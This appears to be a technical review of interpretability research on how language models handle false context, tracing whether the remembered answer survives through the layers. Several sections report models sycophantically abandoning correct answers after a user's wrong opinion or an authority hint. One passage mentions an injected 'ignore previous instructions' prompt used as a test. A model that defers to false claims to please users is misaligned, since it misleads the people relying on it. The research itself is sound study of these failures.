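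In the lower layers, accuracy was similar with right and wrong examples. It then diverged sharply, continuing to rise with right examples and falling with wrong ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the divergence began between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Answers read from layer 16 of GPT-J were more accurate than the model's output on all but one dataset, and answers read from layer 19 of Llama2-7B were more accurate than its output on all 14.

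Reading a layer with the lens gives the same result as deleting every layer above it. Halawi and colleagues also deleted only the attention heads or only the feed-forward blocks of the late layers, to see which of them caused the fall:

| Model | Wrong examples: full model | Without late layers | Without late attention | Without late feed-forward blocks | Right examples: full model | Without late layers |
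|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

These are average accuracies over the 14 datasets, with standard errors of about 1.5 points. GPT-J gains 10.3 points, over a third of the accuracy it lost because of the wrong examples. GPT2-XL gains 2.7 points, and the gain for GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three, is smaller than its standard error.

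Even in GPT-J, wrong examples already lower accuracy in the middle layers. At layer 16, accuracy is 64.0% with right examples and 47.7% with wrong ones, a gap more than half as large as the final one. The middle layers favour the right label more often than the output does, but this doesn't mean these layers keep it intact until something overwrites it.

The pattern also depends on how the prompt is worded. Halawi and colleagues tried 15 formats for one set of film reviews, and accuracy rose and then fell in 10 of them. They were also surprised to find that stopping at the layer where the curves separate improved accuracy on most datasets even when the examples were correct. Some of the gain must therefore come from late layers doing poorly on these tasks in general, regardless of false information.

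### Attention heads that copy the wrong label

In GPT-J, deleting the late attention heads alone helped as much as deleting the late layers altogether, while deleting the feed-forward blocks made almost no difference. Halawi and colleagues therefore looked for particular heads that fetch wrong labels from the examples. They gave each head a score:

score = A(same class) − A(other classes) / (number of labels − 1)

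A is the head's total attention from the new item to the labels of the earlier examples in question. A head scores high if, at "beet", it attends to the labels that followed "tomato" and "garlic" but not to those that followed animals or sports. High-scoring heads are called false induction heads, after induction heads, which continue a pattern by copying whatever came after a similar token earlier in the text.

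The five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, were chosen using only a toy task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals. Setting these heads to zero shrank the accuracy gap between prompts with right and wrong examples by 38.9% on average over the 14 real datasets, and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points when the examples were right. Setting five random heads to zero barely reduced the gap. On the toy task, the five chosen heads raised the wrong label's score by 6.5 more than the right label's, whereas random sets of five raised the two about equally.

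This is good causal evidence that a few late heads bring in the wrong label. It also fits the idea that the right label is still available but overridden, since the model outputs it more often once the wrong label is weaker. But deleting the heads leaves about 61% of the gap. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of the responsible components, or that setting a head to zero puts later layers in a state that doesn't occur in normal use. The wrong examples could equally have kept the right label from forming at all in the remaining cases.

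### A score that a biased lens would also get

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, reports what looks like a much cleaner case. The main task is to decide whether a short description fits a dog or a cat, as in "barks, fetches sticks: dog". In the misleading prompts, all eight examples are labeled "cat" and the test item describes a dog. The control prompts use both labels equally often. Liu applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. At layers 9 to 11, accuracy was about 100% with both kinds of prompt. By layer 14 it had dropped to 0% with the misleading prompts, while the control ended at 49%. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer in its middle layers and overrides it in the upper ones.

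Liu counts a lens reading as correct if "dog" scores higher than "cat", but all the test items describe dogs. Leaving out cat items makes sense when scoring the model's output, because when every example says "cat", the model gets them right trivially and including them would hide the effect. For the lens, however, leaving them out removes the only check on whether the reading depends on the description.

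Suppose the difference between the two scores at some layer is

score("dog") − score("cat") = b + c·x

where x is +1 for a description of a dog and −1 for a description of a cat. Here b is the lens's constant lean towards "dog", and c is how much the description matters. If b = 0 and c = 2, the lens is right about every dog and every cat. If b = 2 and c = 0, it puts "dog" first for everything and contains no information about the animal, yet it still scores 100% on dogs. Accuracy on dog items alone can't tell these two cases apart.

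Liu acknowledges that the lens can be badly calibrated but argues that comparing the two conditions controls for this, because both use the same lens and the same target word. That argument works for the upper layers, where the conditions differ, but not for layers 9 to 11. There, the evidence for an encoded answer is that both conditions read 100%, and a bias shared by both would produce the same result.

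The control gives another reason for doubt. Its examples are balanced, yet accuracy falls from about 100% in the middle layers to 49%, which is chance level. Either the upper layers discard a correct answer half the time even without misleading labels, or the middle layers never held it that reliably. However, the models that Liu tested without examples reached 90% to 100% on these tasks, so Llama can probably tell a dog from a cat, and it would be odd if no layer represented the difference. It is therefore plausible that Llama encodes the answer, but this doesn't show that the lens found it.

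Reversing the labels would show whether a constant lean towards "dog" explains the result. If all the examples said "dog", the item described a cat, and the lens still put "cat" first at layers 9 to 11, such a lean could not be the explanation. Liu reversed the labels but reports only the models' outputs. Accuracy on cats was 0% at three model sizes and 10% at 6.9 billion parameters. In a version with four animals, Llama-3.2-1B also got 0% on cats after examples that all said "dog". Misleading labels evidently affect the output in both directions, but these results don't show what happens in the middle layers. Scoring each label against its own median, as Halawi and colleagues did, would also show whether the lean is the explanation, if the test included cats.

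Liu bases the causal claim on activation patching instead of the lens. In Pythia-1B, replacing the attention outputs at layers 7, 10 and 11 with those from a control prompt about the same animal raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the control's 0.443. In Llama, patching five layers closed 89% of the gap. These layers clearly carry the difference between the two prompts. But the control's examples included the label "dog", so the patch may have introduced the answer.

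Deleting components is more informative here because it brings in nothing from another run. When Liu set to zero the heads in Pythia-1B that contributed most directly to "cat", the probability of "dog" stayed near zero, and accuracy on the control prompts fell. If those heads had been masking an intact "dog" signal, it should have emerged, as the right label partly did in GPT-J. Liu attributes the failure to other pathways that compensate for the missing heads. That is possible, but the result also fits the explanation that "dog" was never a strong candidate in the misleading run.

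### Asking the activations about a named answer

*Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) is the most direct attempt to follow both the model's own answer and a retrieved document's conflicting answer through the layers. Its entity-aware probe takes the candidate answer as an input, so the same probe can test different candidates without a separate output for each. The researcher marks a name, such as "Paris" or "London", with special tokens, and the probe detects whether a given hidden state contains information about it.

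The model has never seen the special tokens, so it has to learn how to process them. The paper trains a low-rank update, known as LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds a small correction:

W′ = W + B·A

At rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, this means training about 65,000 numbers while 16.8 million stay frozen.

The paper first uses an attribution experiment to check that the probe accurately detects information about arbitrary entities, then traces entities through the layers. When the document and memory agree, the shared answer builds up gradually, and how much has built up determines its influence on the output. When they disagree, the conflicting knowledge "maintains a residual presence across layers". On this account, the document's answer doesn't erase the remembered one, which can still be decoded. This claim is about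 documents themselves, so it doesn't rely on an analogy with misleading examples.

The trained update might itself create the signal it is meant to detect. Its small size offers some protection, because a rank-8 correction has little room to memorise the world's capitals, which a large probe might do. But memorisation may be unnecessary, because the frozen weights beside the update already contain the facts. If the marked word "Paris" passes through those weights together with information about France, the model's own association between the two could produce a positive reading, even when the activations under examination contained only "France". That reading would show only that the fact is in the weights.

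Good accuracy in an attribution experiment doesn't rule out a general association between question and answer, because such an association would also improve accuracy. One test is to keep the passage and the mention of France but ask about something else, such as the currency. Answering that question doesn't require the capital, so if "Paris" reads just as strongly, the reading reflects a general association with France. Another test is to measure the reading for a different French city, such as Lyon. A "residual presence" is meaningful only to the extent that it exceeds the readings in these comparisons.

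The paper also reports that information from memory and from the document moves between tokens through distinct sets of attention heads. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) rejects this division into exclusive memory heads and context heads. It finds that heads carry memory and context in superposition, with both mixed in the same head's output. One way to uncover the remembered answer is to switch off the heads that carry the document. This leaves the answer intact if the heads are separate, but removes part of it too if they are shared. In that case, failing to recover "Paris" is weak evidence that it was absent.

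*Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) measures the contributions of memory and context in a two-dimensional subspace rather than on a single scale, so both can be high at the same token. In three open models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, explanations that stayed faithful to the context drew on both in balanced amounts, so memory evidently stays active when the text follows the document. But the method doesn't show which answer the memory contribution supports. A high reading could reflect grammar, general knowledge about France, or the remembered answer, "Paris".

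### Whether misleading examples can stand in for documents

The results from Halawi and colleagues and from Liu concern misleading examples, and applying them to documents assumes that both kinds of prompt mislead a model in the same way. The main experiment in *Overthinking the Truth* gives good reason to doubt this. When the examples consistently swap "Positive" and "Negative", the model has to classify a glowing review as positive before it can apply the swap and write "Negative". The heads that Halawi and colleagues found work this way, since they attend to labels that followed items of the same class. It is unsurprising to find the correct classification in the middle layers, because the model needs it to produce the wrong answer.

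Copying "London" from a passage requires no such step. An attention head can find the word that follows "the capital of France is" and carry it to the end of the prompt, whether or not the model has retrieved "Paris". The source of the right answer also differs. The model can read a review's sentiment from the prompt, but when a passage replaces "Paris" with "London", the model has to retrieve "Paris" from its weights.

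This argument covers only some of what Halawi and colleagues found. They also tested examples with random labels, where there is no consistent swap to apply and a model could copy without classifying anything. Intermediate layers again did better than the output, although random labels reduced GPT-J's accuracy only about half as much as swapped ones did. Another test replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". Early readings then no longer beat chance, so the middle layers had been favouring the correct label because of what the word means. This is a closer parallel to "Paris", since in both cases something learned in training favours one word over another. It also raises the same worry, because a glowing review may suggest the word "Positive" by association alone.

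Liu's prompts don't need the true class as an intermediate step either, since a model can answer "cat" every time without reading the description. However, Liu argues that the models aren't responding to a false claim. When the examples carried assorted nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those labels and less than 0.2% on "dog". They seem to treat the labels in the examples as the list of permitted answers. Unlike a passage that falsely gives London as the capital of France, a column of nonsense labels makes no claim about dogs.

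The type of model may also matter. Liu's main results come from base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still failed when given raw text, but in the chat format it was trained on, the gap between misleading and balanced examples shrank to 18 points. The three instruction-tuned models that Halawi and colleagues tested showed the usual pattern, but they were based on GPT2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which are much older than the models people now use with documents.

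Halawi and colleagues tried one prompt closer to a misleading document. They told GPT-NeoX to ignore its previous instructions and output "NONE", and over eight tasks the answer read from layer 20 was more accurate than the model's final answer. They describe this analysis as preliminary. The result suggests that inserted text can determine the output late in the computation, but this text was an instruction, and a model can follow an instruction to write "NONE" without any conflict about the facts.

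A direct test would need few new methods. It would take questions that the model answers reliably, add a contradicting passage, keep only the runs in which the model gives the document's answer, and measure the score of the remembered answer at every layer. Subtracting the average score of "Paris" on similar prompts whose answer is another city would remove any general lean towards "Paris". The currency question would show how much of the remaining score comes from association with France.

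### Once favoured or still held

Even a clean result from such a test would not show what happened to "Paris" after the layer where it led, because lens accuracy records only which candidate scores higher. Suppose that at layer 16 "Paris" scores 8 and "London" 6, and that at layer 28 "London" scores 12. If "Paris" still scores 8, the signal for the remembered answer has survived. If "Paris" has dropped to 1, later layers have removed or suppressed most of that signal. Accuracy falls from 100% to 0% in both cases, so the drop in Liu's curve is compatible with both retention and loss.

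Following the score of "Paris" by itself is better, but that score can fall even when nothing has been removed. LayerNorm divides the vector by the overall spread of its components, and the residual stream generally grows as layers add to it. If the part that favours "Paris" stays the same while the rest of the vector doubles in size, its lens score falls by about half. Running the same question with an agreeing or irrelevant passage and comparing the scores at the same layer helps to separate this rescaling from a real loss.

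The lens also reads one token at a time. "Paris" is usually a single token, but many names span several. For "United Nations", the lens shows "United", which could also begin "United States" or "United Kingdom". An early reading of that token shows at most that one of these names is a candidate.

Halawi and colleagues argue that the lens is still better evidence than a trained probe, because the lens is accurate only if the answer lies along a direction from which the model later decodes its output. This is an advantage, particularly over a probe that retrains part of the model, but it doesn't show that the layers in between use the information the lens decodes. *Slot Machines*, which studies how models track several entities in one text, reports a gap between the information available in activations and the information a model uses.

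The model's ordinary output is also a useful baseline, because a model that writes "London" still assigns a probability to every other word, and "Paris" may come second. An intermediate reading adds evidence of a hidden answer only if it recovers "Paris" more reliably than that final ranking does. Halawi and colleagues' scoring allows this comparison because it measures each label's probability against that label's own median, which gives the output credit for a right label that came second. On this measure, the intermediate reading beats the output by 10 points for GPT-J with wrong examples.

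## What the document does to the remembered answer's signal

A false passage can lower the score of "Paris" in two ways. It may add so much to the activation vector that the part favouring "Paris" becomes a smaller share of the whole, or it may push the vector away from "Paris". Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Simulated Adoption*, measured both effects and concluded that a false context changes the vector's direction without erasing the true answer. Their measurements show the change in direction, but not that the true answer remains.

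### Length and direction

Zhang and Lin took 150 questions each from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version. They added contexts that presented a wrong answer as fact or as the preferred choice, for example as a new discovery, for a total of 1,500 trials. They tested Qwen-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B, and analysed only trials in which the model answered correctly without the context and switched to the false answer with it. This avoids a problem with Zhao and colleagues' conflict probe, whose data mixed cases where the model followed the passage with cases where it resisted.

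At each layer they recorded the activation h at the last token and computed the correct answer's score, or logit:

L = (h / ‖h‖) · w

Here w is the output vector of the correct word, meaning its row in the model's output matrix. Dividing by the length ‖h‖ stands in for the model's normalisation step, so only the direction of h affects the score. If the context changes the activation from h_base to h_new = h_base + Δ, the two measures are

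γ = ‖h_base‖ / ‖h_new‖

cos θ = (Δ · w) / (‖Δ‖·‖w‖)

The norm ratio γ is below 1 if the vector grew. The cosine is 1 if the change points towards the correct word, 0 if it is perpendicular, and −1 if it points directly away. It follows from these definitions that

L_new = γ · (L_base + ‖Δ‖·‖w‖·cos θ / ‖h_base‖)

| Model | Norm ratio γ | Effect of γ alone on the score | Cosine of the change with the correct word |
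|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.978 | Falls by about 2% | −0.060 |
| Qwen-3-4B | About 1.01 | Rises by about 1% | −0.115 |
| GLM-4-9B | About 1.06 | Rises by about 6% | −0.146 |

Zhang and Lin found that the correct word's score fell sharply in all three models, often from strongly positive to around zero or below. Growth of the vector can't explain this drop. They describe the growth in Llama as significant, and it is statistically, but it lowers the score by only 2%. In the other two models the vector shrank slightly, which by itself would have raised the score.

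They call the alternative "orthogonal interference" because the cosines are much closer to 0 than to −1. But an exactly perpendicular change can't explain the collapse either. With cos θ = 0, the formula reduces to L_new = γ · L_base, and the score again falls by 2% in Llama and rises in the others. A perpendicular change could still make the model output the wrong answer by raising that answer's score, but it could not bring the correct answer's score down to zero. Nearly all of that fall must therefore come from the part of the change that opposes the correct word.

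### How a small cosine can remove the whole score

The opposing part is small relative to the total change but too large to be chance. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. That is 0.016 for Llama and GLM, which have 4,096 dimensions, and 0.020 for Qwen, which has 2,560. GLM's cosine of −0.146 is therefore about nine standard deviations from zero, Qwen's is nearly six and Llama's is nearly four.

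However, activations are not random vectors. Adding any text to a prompt might shift them in a direction that lowers the scores of many words at once. The opposition would then not be specific to the correct answer. One could test this by measuring the same cosine for the wrong options that the context didn't mention, or by adding a context of similar length that agrees with the model.

The cosine measures how closely the change lines up with the "Paris" direction, so how much of the score is removed also depends on the size of the change. Suppose an activation has length 100 and its component along "Paris" is 10. Deleting that component leaves a vector of length 99.5, so the norm ratio is 1.005 and the cosine is −1. Now suppose the passage also changes the activation by 68 in directions unrelated to "Paris", because it brings in London, a different style and so on. The cosine shrinks to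 about −0.146, the value for GLM, even though the "Paris" component is still completely removed.

Zhang and Lin don't report the size of the change, so we can't use their cosines to calculate what fraction of the remembered answer's signal the document removes. With the same starting component of 10, the change would have to be 68% of the activation's original length to cancel that component in GLM, 87% in Qwen and 167% in Llama. The figure for Llama seems too high, since the new vector would then point more than 90 degrees away from the old one. Llama's starting component was probably smaller, or its score fell less, or its cosine varied a lot around the average from trial to trial.

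They also found that the cosine predicts the size of the drop well, with an R² of 0.90 in Qwen and 0.87 in GLM, where 1 is a perfect fit. Much of this fit follows from the formula, because the drop is proportional to −cos θ when γ is close to 1 and the changes are of similar size. The score falls most in the trials where the change is least perpendicular, which is also evidence against the idea of a harmless sideways push.

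### Stable length and preserved knowledge

Zhang and Lin's argument that the correct answer survives depends mainly on the vector keeping its length. They argue that subtracting the correct word's direction would be ineffective, because normalisation cancels a change in length alone. This would be true if the activation lay entirely along that direction. But in the example above, the "Paris" component is 10 in a vector of length 100, so deleting it removes the word's score while barely changing the vector's length.

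There are also reasons to expect stable activation lengths whatever happens to the remembered answer. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) attributes this stability to normalisation, which keeps lengths within a narrow range, so activations vary mostly in direction. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, found similar stability in a test with no misleading context. He appended either a correct or an incorrect word to 300 queries about finance, medicine and transport, and measured how far each word moved the activation from its state before the word. Across six models, the average ratio of the two movements' lengths stayed within 5.5% of 1, while the cosine similarity between their directions fell to between 0.65 and 0.80 in the middle layers.

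Marín calls this an observation rather than a causal account. The divergence might come from the model rejecting a wrong fact or just from processing a different word, and he notes that only a control with random words could distinguish the two explanations. Zhang and Lin's result has the same ambiguity, since a long irrelevant passage might also rotate the activation.

They then infer that Qwen and GLM adopt the false answer confidently, because confusion would have made the vectors longer. But their own derivation shows that length has no effect on the scores once the model normalises the vector, so measuring confidence requires the output probabilities.

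Zhang and Lin's claim that direction dominates also compares a small change in length with a change in direction of unknown size. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) addresses this problem by moving activations the same distance in its tests of length and direction, so that a larger effect can't simply reflect a larger change. Zhang and Lin could not match the sizes this way because they only observed the changes that the contexts caused.

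### Simulated adoption or reorganisation

Zhang and Lin describe the models in their abstract as "effectively simulating adoption while preserving the original structural magnitude", but they write in their results that the model "fundamentally reorganizes its internal representation" to favour the context. These descriptions are hard to reconcile if both concern activations, because a model that only simulates adoption should keep some representation of its own answer, while a fundamental reorganisation might leave none.

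Both can be true if the knowledge survives in the weights. Zhang and Lin say that the rotation leaves parametric memory intact, but so does any prompt. Their evidence about the activations during the run is a norm ratio and a cosine. They did not train a probe to recover the correct answer from the runs in which the model gave the false one.

The measurements suggest, if anything, that the signal is lost. The correct word's score is by definition the activation's component along w, scaled by length, so a score near zero means that this component is nearly gone. The collapse was steepest in the last fifth of the layers, where the model forms its output. The answer could still be encoded in another direction, in a form that the output matrix doesn't read, but neither the norm ratio nor the cosine with w can detect that.

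In the toy network studied in *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), training suppressed one output almost completely, but a useful signal remained below the threshold at which the output unit switches on. Restoring a single bias value partly exposed that signal. The paper explicitly doesn't claim that language models work this way.

Zhang and Lin also suggest that a slight disturbance to the context could make the model switch from the adopted answer back to the remembered one. The prediction is useful because it concerns behaviour, but they did not test it.

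### Evidence for erasure

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) concludes, contrary to Zhang and Lin, that a false hint erased the correct answer when it changed the model's response. Joswin and colleagues gave three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters medical exam questions with a false hint, such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B." They trained probes to read the correct letter from activations without the hint, then tested them on activations with the hint. In Gemma-2-9B, on questions where the hint changed the answer, probe accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28, below the 25% expected by chance. The probes kept working on questions where the hint did not change the answer. Joswin and colleagues inferred erasure because linear and non-linear probes both failed.

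Accuracy so far below chance is a sign that the probes were still reading something and systematically predicting another letter. Joswin and colleagues recognise this, and explain that the hinted answer now occupies the subspace the probes learned to read. But the model was about to output the correct letter on most of the training questions, so the probes may have learned to read the upcoming output. Such probes would fail whenever the answer changed, even if the correct letter were still readable elsewhere. Testing whether the correct answer was erased requires training a new probe on the hinted activations, which Joswin and colleagues did not try.

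Joswin and colleagues also took the difference between the hinted and unhinted activations for each question, the same quantity as Zhang and Lin's Δ, and added it to the unhinted run at the critical layer. This switched 63% to 82% of answers to the hinted letter. Adding the average difference over all questions switched at most 7%, no better than a random vector. They conclude that there is no general "trust the physician" direction, but the average may have failed partly because the differences for hints of A, B, C and D would tend to cancel out.

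### An answer that the model never writes

Erasure and displacement both assume that the correct answer reached the last token in the first place. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, suggest that it doesn't. They put a user's wrong opinion before MMLU questions and applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B, scoring each option x at every layer as

DS(x) = (score of x − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

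With the opinion in the prompt, the correct option never gained a strong lead, and the wrong one overtook it at about layer 19. Wang and colleagues infer that the opinion prevents the preference for the correct answer from forming. Their measure can't quite show this, because an option's DS depends on the top score. If the correct option scores 8 and the other three score 2, its DS is 1. If the user's option then rises to 20, the correct option's DS drops to 0.33, although its own score and its lead over the other two options haven't changed.

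*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the same idea. It studies questions that a model answers correctly until the user states a wrong opinion. The researchers trained separate probes for the runs with and without the opinion, which avoids the main weakness in Joswin and colleagues' test. The probes read the output of individual attention heads at the last token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads that fetch the answer, at layer 17 and above, strongly encoded the correct option when the user gave no opinion and the user's option when they did. Other heads had brought in the user's opinion several layers earlier. On this account, the opinion leads the answer-fetching heads to fetch the wrong option, rather than to fetch the right one and then lose it.

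Chen and colleagues found one exception. When the user merely asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, several heads strongly encoded that answer while the model was abandoning it, apparently to suppress it. But the model had written the answer earlier in the conversation, so the heads could copy it from there.

In multiple-choice tests, the prompt always contains the correct option, which may remain encoded at its own position even if that information never reaches the last token. An open question, such as "What is the capital of France?", lists no options, so it has no such position to read. All of these studies except Zhang and Lin's also use a person's opinion rather than information presented as fact, and models may handle the two differently.

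### Telling displacement from erasure

Whether an answer has been erased depends on the readout used to look for it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost always produce different activations, and built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from them. Anyone who recovers "What is the capital of France?" can look up the answer, so in this sense no document erases "Paris". A more useful test is whether a simple readout that doesn't know the facts itself can still pick out the remembered answer.

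The most informative measurement would be to train a new probe only on runs in which the model followed the document, with each run labelled by the model's remembered answer. Multiple-choice questions with shuffled options suit this well, because a small probe can't work out the correct letter for a question it hasn't seen unless the model's activations encode it. If the probe can read the document's letter, it can rule that letter out and guess among the other three, so the baseline accuracy is 33% rather than 25%.

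*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar measurement on a task in which models had to report a variable's value. When a model gave a wrong value, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right one with 73.9% accuracy, 37 times chance. The task involved variables rather than remembered facts, but the result shows that the correct answer can still be read from the final layer when the model outputs a wrong one.

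In a knowledge conflict, if the document displaces the answer's signal, the new probe should succeed in the late layers, where a probe trained without the document fails. If the document erases the answer, the new probe should succeed in the middle layers, and then its accuracy should drop to 33%. If the model never writes the answer at the last token, the new probe's accuracy should stay near 33% in all layers, though the probe might still succeed at the position of the correct option.

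If one probe failed to find the remembered answer, other kinds would need to be tried, because one type can miss what another finds. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), which deliberately removes information from activations, checks the removal with neural networks, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier. After it removed gender from representations of short biographies, the three additional types it tried came within 0.6 to 3.1 points of the accuracy achieved by always guessing the more common gender.

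## Restoring the remembered answer by intervening on the model

Interventions are stronger evidence than readouts because they test whether the model itself can use the remembered answer. If changing one component makes the model write "Paris" while the false passage is still in the prompt, that component influences the answer, and the model can still produce "Paris" despite the passage.

It is harder to say where "Paris" came from. Suppose a researcher adds an edit e to the last token's activation after layer ℓ. The output then depends on four things:

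output = F(h(ℓ), e, K, W)

K stands for the activations at all earlier tokens, which attention heads can still read, and W for the weights of the layers above ℓ. "Paris" could come from h(ℓ) or K, from a new lookup in W, or from the edit itself, as "dog" may have in Liu's patches. Editing a higher layer leaves fewer layers for a new lookup, so a lookup is a less likely explanation when the edit succeeds there.

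### Attention heads that suppress copying

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, made an early attempt at this by adjusting attention heads. They gave Pythia-1.4B false statements about capital cities, found heads that favoured either the fact or the false answer, and multiplied the strength of those heads by a constant. According to *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025), weakening a head that favoured the fact made factual answers much rarer, but strengthening such heads never raised the share of factual answers above 20%.

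Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, got further with GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters and 12 layers. Their prompts have the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". On 10,000 of them, GPT-2 repeated the false word 96% of the time. To see what each head contributed, they applied the output matrix to the vector it adds at the last token and calculated

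Δ = score of the false word − score of the fact

Several heads in the later layers had a large positive Δ, meaning they promote the false word. Two heads supplied about 70% of the total negative Δ. These two attend mainly to "Google", as the copying heads do, and lower its score. They hardly raise the score of "Apple", which one would expect them to bring in from the token "iPhone". When Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, factual answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. When they multiplied the two heads' attention to the false word by five, factual answers rose to about 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised factual answers from 30% to about 50%.

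The two GPT-2 heads are in the last two layers, so the model has almost no opportunity to look up "Apple" after they act. If they lower the score of "Google" and the model outputs "Apple", then "Apple" was probably close behind already. Restoring the answer this late is therefore better evidence that the fact was present than restoring it from the middle layers would be. But the result may add little to the model's ordinary output, which also shows which word ranked second.

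Ortu and colleagues also found that both scores rose steadily through the layers at the last token, from below 1 to around 15, so the false word outscored the fact without the fact's score falling. The model seems to have retained the fact, though only a comparison with other company names, such as "Sony", would show how much of the increase is specific to "Apple".

### What two re-examinations found

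Two teams at the University of Amsterdam each reproduced the main effect of the heads in 2025. Campregher and colleagues also boosted random heads in the same layers of GPT-2. At moderate strengths, the model still mostly gave the false word, so the effect depends on the particular heads.

A bigger problem was that on almost half of the GPT-2 prompts, the "fact" wasn't the model's remembered answer. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only prompts that the model completes correctly when there is no false statement, but Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts met this condition, compared with 9,137 of the 10,000 for Pythia. After they filtered the data properly, boosting the two heads still raised factual answers from 5% to 46%.

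Many prompts also contain the correct answer. If the subject is "Microsoft Office 2007", for instance, the model can copy "Microsoft" without recalling anything. Campregher and colleagues found that this was true of 62% of the GPT-2 prompts. When the heads were boosted tenfold to suppress the document's answer, GPT-2 gave the fact on 71% of those prompts but on only 23% of the rest, where it had to recall the fact. On another 45% of the rest, it gave neither the fact nor the false word. Some of the failures may be facts that GPT-2 never knew, and some may come from the disruption that strong boosting causes. Pythia did better on prompts that didn't contain the fact, where boosting raised its factual answers from about 30% to 40%.

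The two teams agree with Ortu and colleagues that the heads work by suppression, but Campregher and colleagues dispute that the heads target only false statements. Campregher and colleagues replaced the false statement with a true one, so that the prompt read, in effect, "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Boosting the heads now made the models less accurate. GPT-2's share of factual answers fell below 90% with fivefold boosting and below 70% with tenfold, and Pythia began to answer with words like "the" and "also". The heads evidently suppress repetition whether or not the repeated word is true, so their activity does not show that the model has detected an error.

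The effect is also smaller in a newer model. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found an equivalent head that clearly promotes the false word, but the heads favouring the fact were less concentrated. Disabling the false-word head or boosting the strongest fact-favouring head raised factual answers only from 15% to 22%. The heads may be less specialised in Llama, or the lens used to select them may have missed the important ones.

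Changing the prompt can restore the remembered answer as much as changing the heads does. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 gave the fact on 49.8% of the prompts with no intervention. Boosting the heads raised this to a reported 94%, but the figure is 64% of all 4,329 prompts when it includes the more than 1,300 answers that matched neither candidate. The question format makes copying harder, which suggests that the original prompts largely measured how strongly a small model repeats a sentence it has just seen.

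### Heads that change sides

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin and colleagues (2024) divided attention heads into those that carry memory and those that carry the document, and proposed PH3, a method that locates and removes the unwanted heads. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* tested how stable those roles are and found memory and context mixed in the same heads.

One experiment used Gemma-2b and questions about capitals, with either a single false sentence or a coherent false passage before the question. After a false sentence, removing head 3 in layer 9 raised the probability of the document's answer by 0.13 and lowered that of the remembered answer by 0.08, so the head had been promoting the remembered answer. After a coherent passage, removing the same head lowered the document's answer by 0.17 and raised the remembered one by 0.09, so there it had been promoting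 the document's answer. Two of the four most influential heads reversed their effect in this way. Campregher and colleagues found a similar reversal across topics in Pythia, where one head promoted the false answer for locations and the factual answer for languages.

Interventions that help individually can also help less when combined. In Gemma, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03 after a coherent passage. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, even though removing each of them alone had helped. Removing a head changes the input to every later layer, so later heads may behave differently.

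Nevertheless, removing heads can restore many answers. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* reports these accuracies for one of its models, averaged over six topics and for capitals alone:

| Intervention | Six topics: no document | Six topics: false sentence | Six topics: false passage | Capitals: no document | Capitals: false sentence | Capitals: false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
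| None | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% | 94.1% | 15.1% | 1.1% |
| Instruction to use memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% | 94.1% | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| PH3, heads chosen from 200 examples | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% | 84.3% | 64.3% | 88.1% |

The result in the last column is the closest to the Paris example. A coherent false passage reduced the model's accuracy on capitals from 94.1% to 1.1%, and removing heads raised it back to 88.1%. Removal adds nothing from another run, so the capitals must have come from the model itself. However, the removed heads may have blocked the lookup of "Paris" in the original run. If so, the lookup happened only after they were removed.

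PH3 also lowers accuracy when the model answers without a document, by 17 points on average. For book authors, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 33.3%, and PH3 restored no correct authors after a false passage. It may have removed the route to the right author along with the route to the wrong one.

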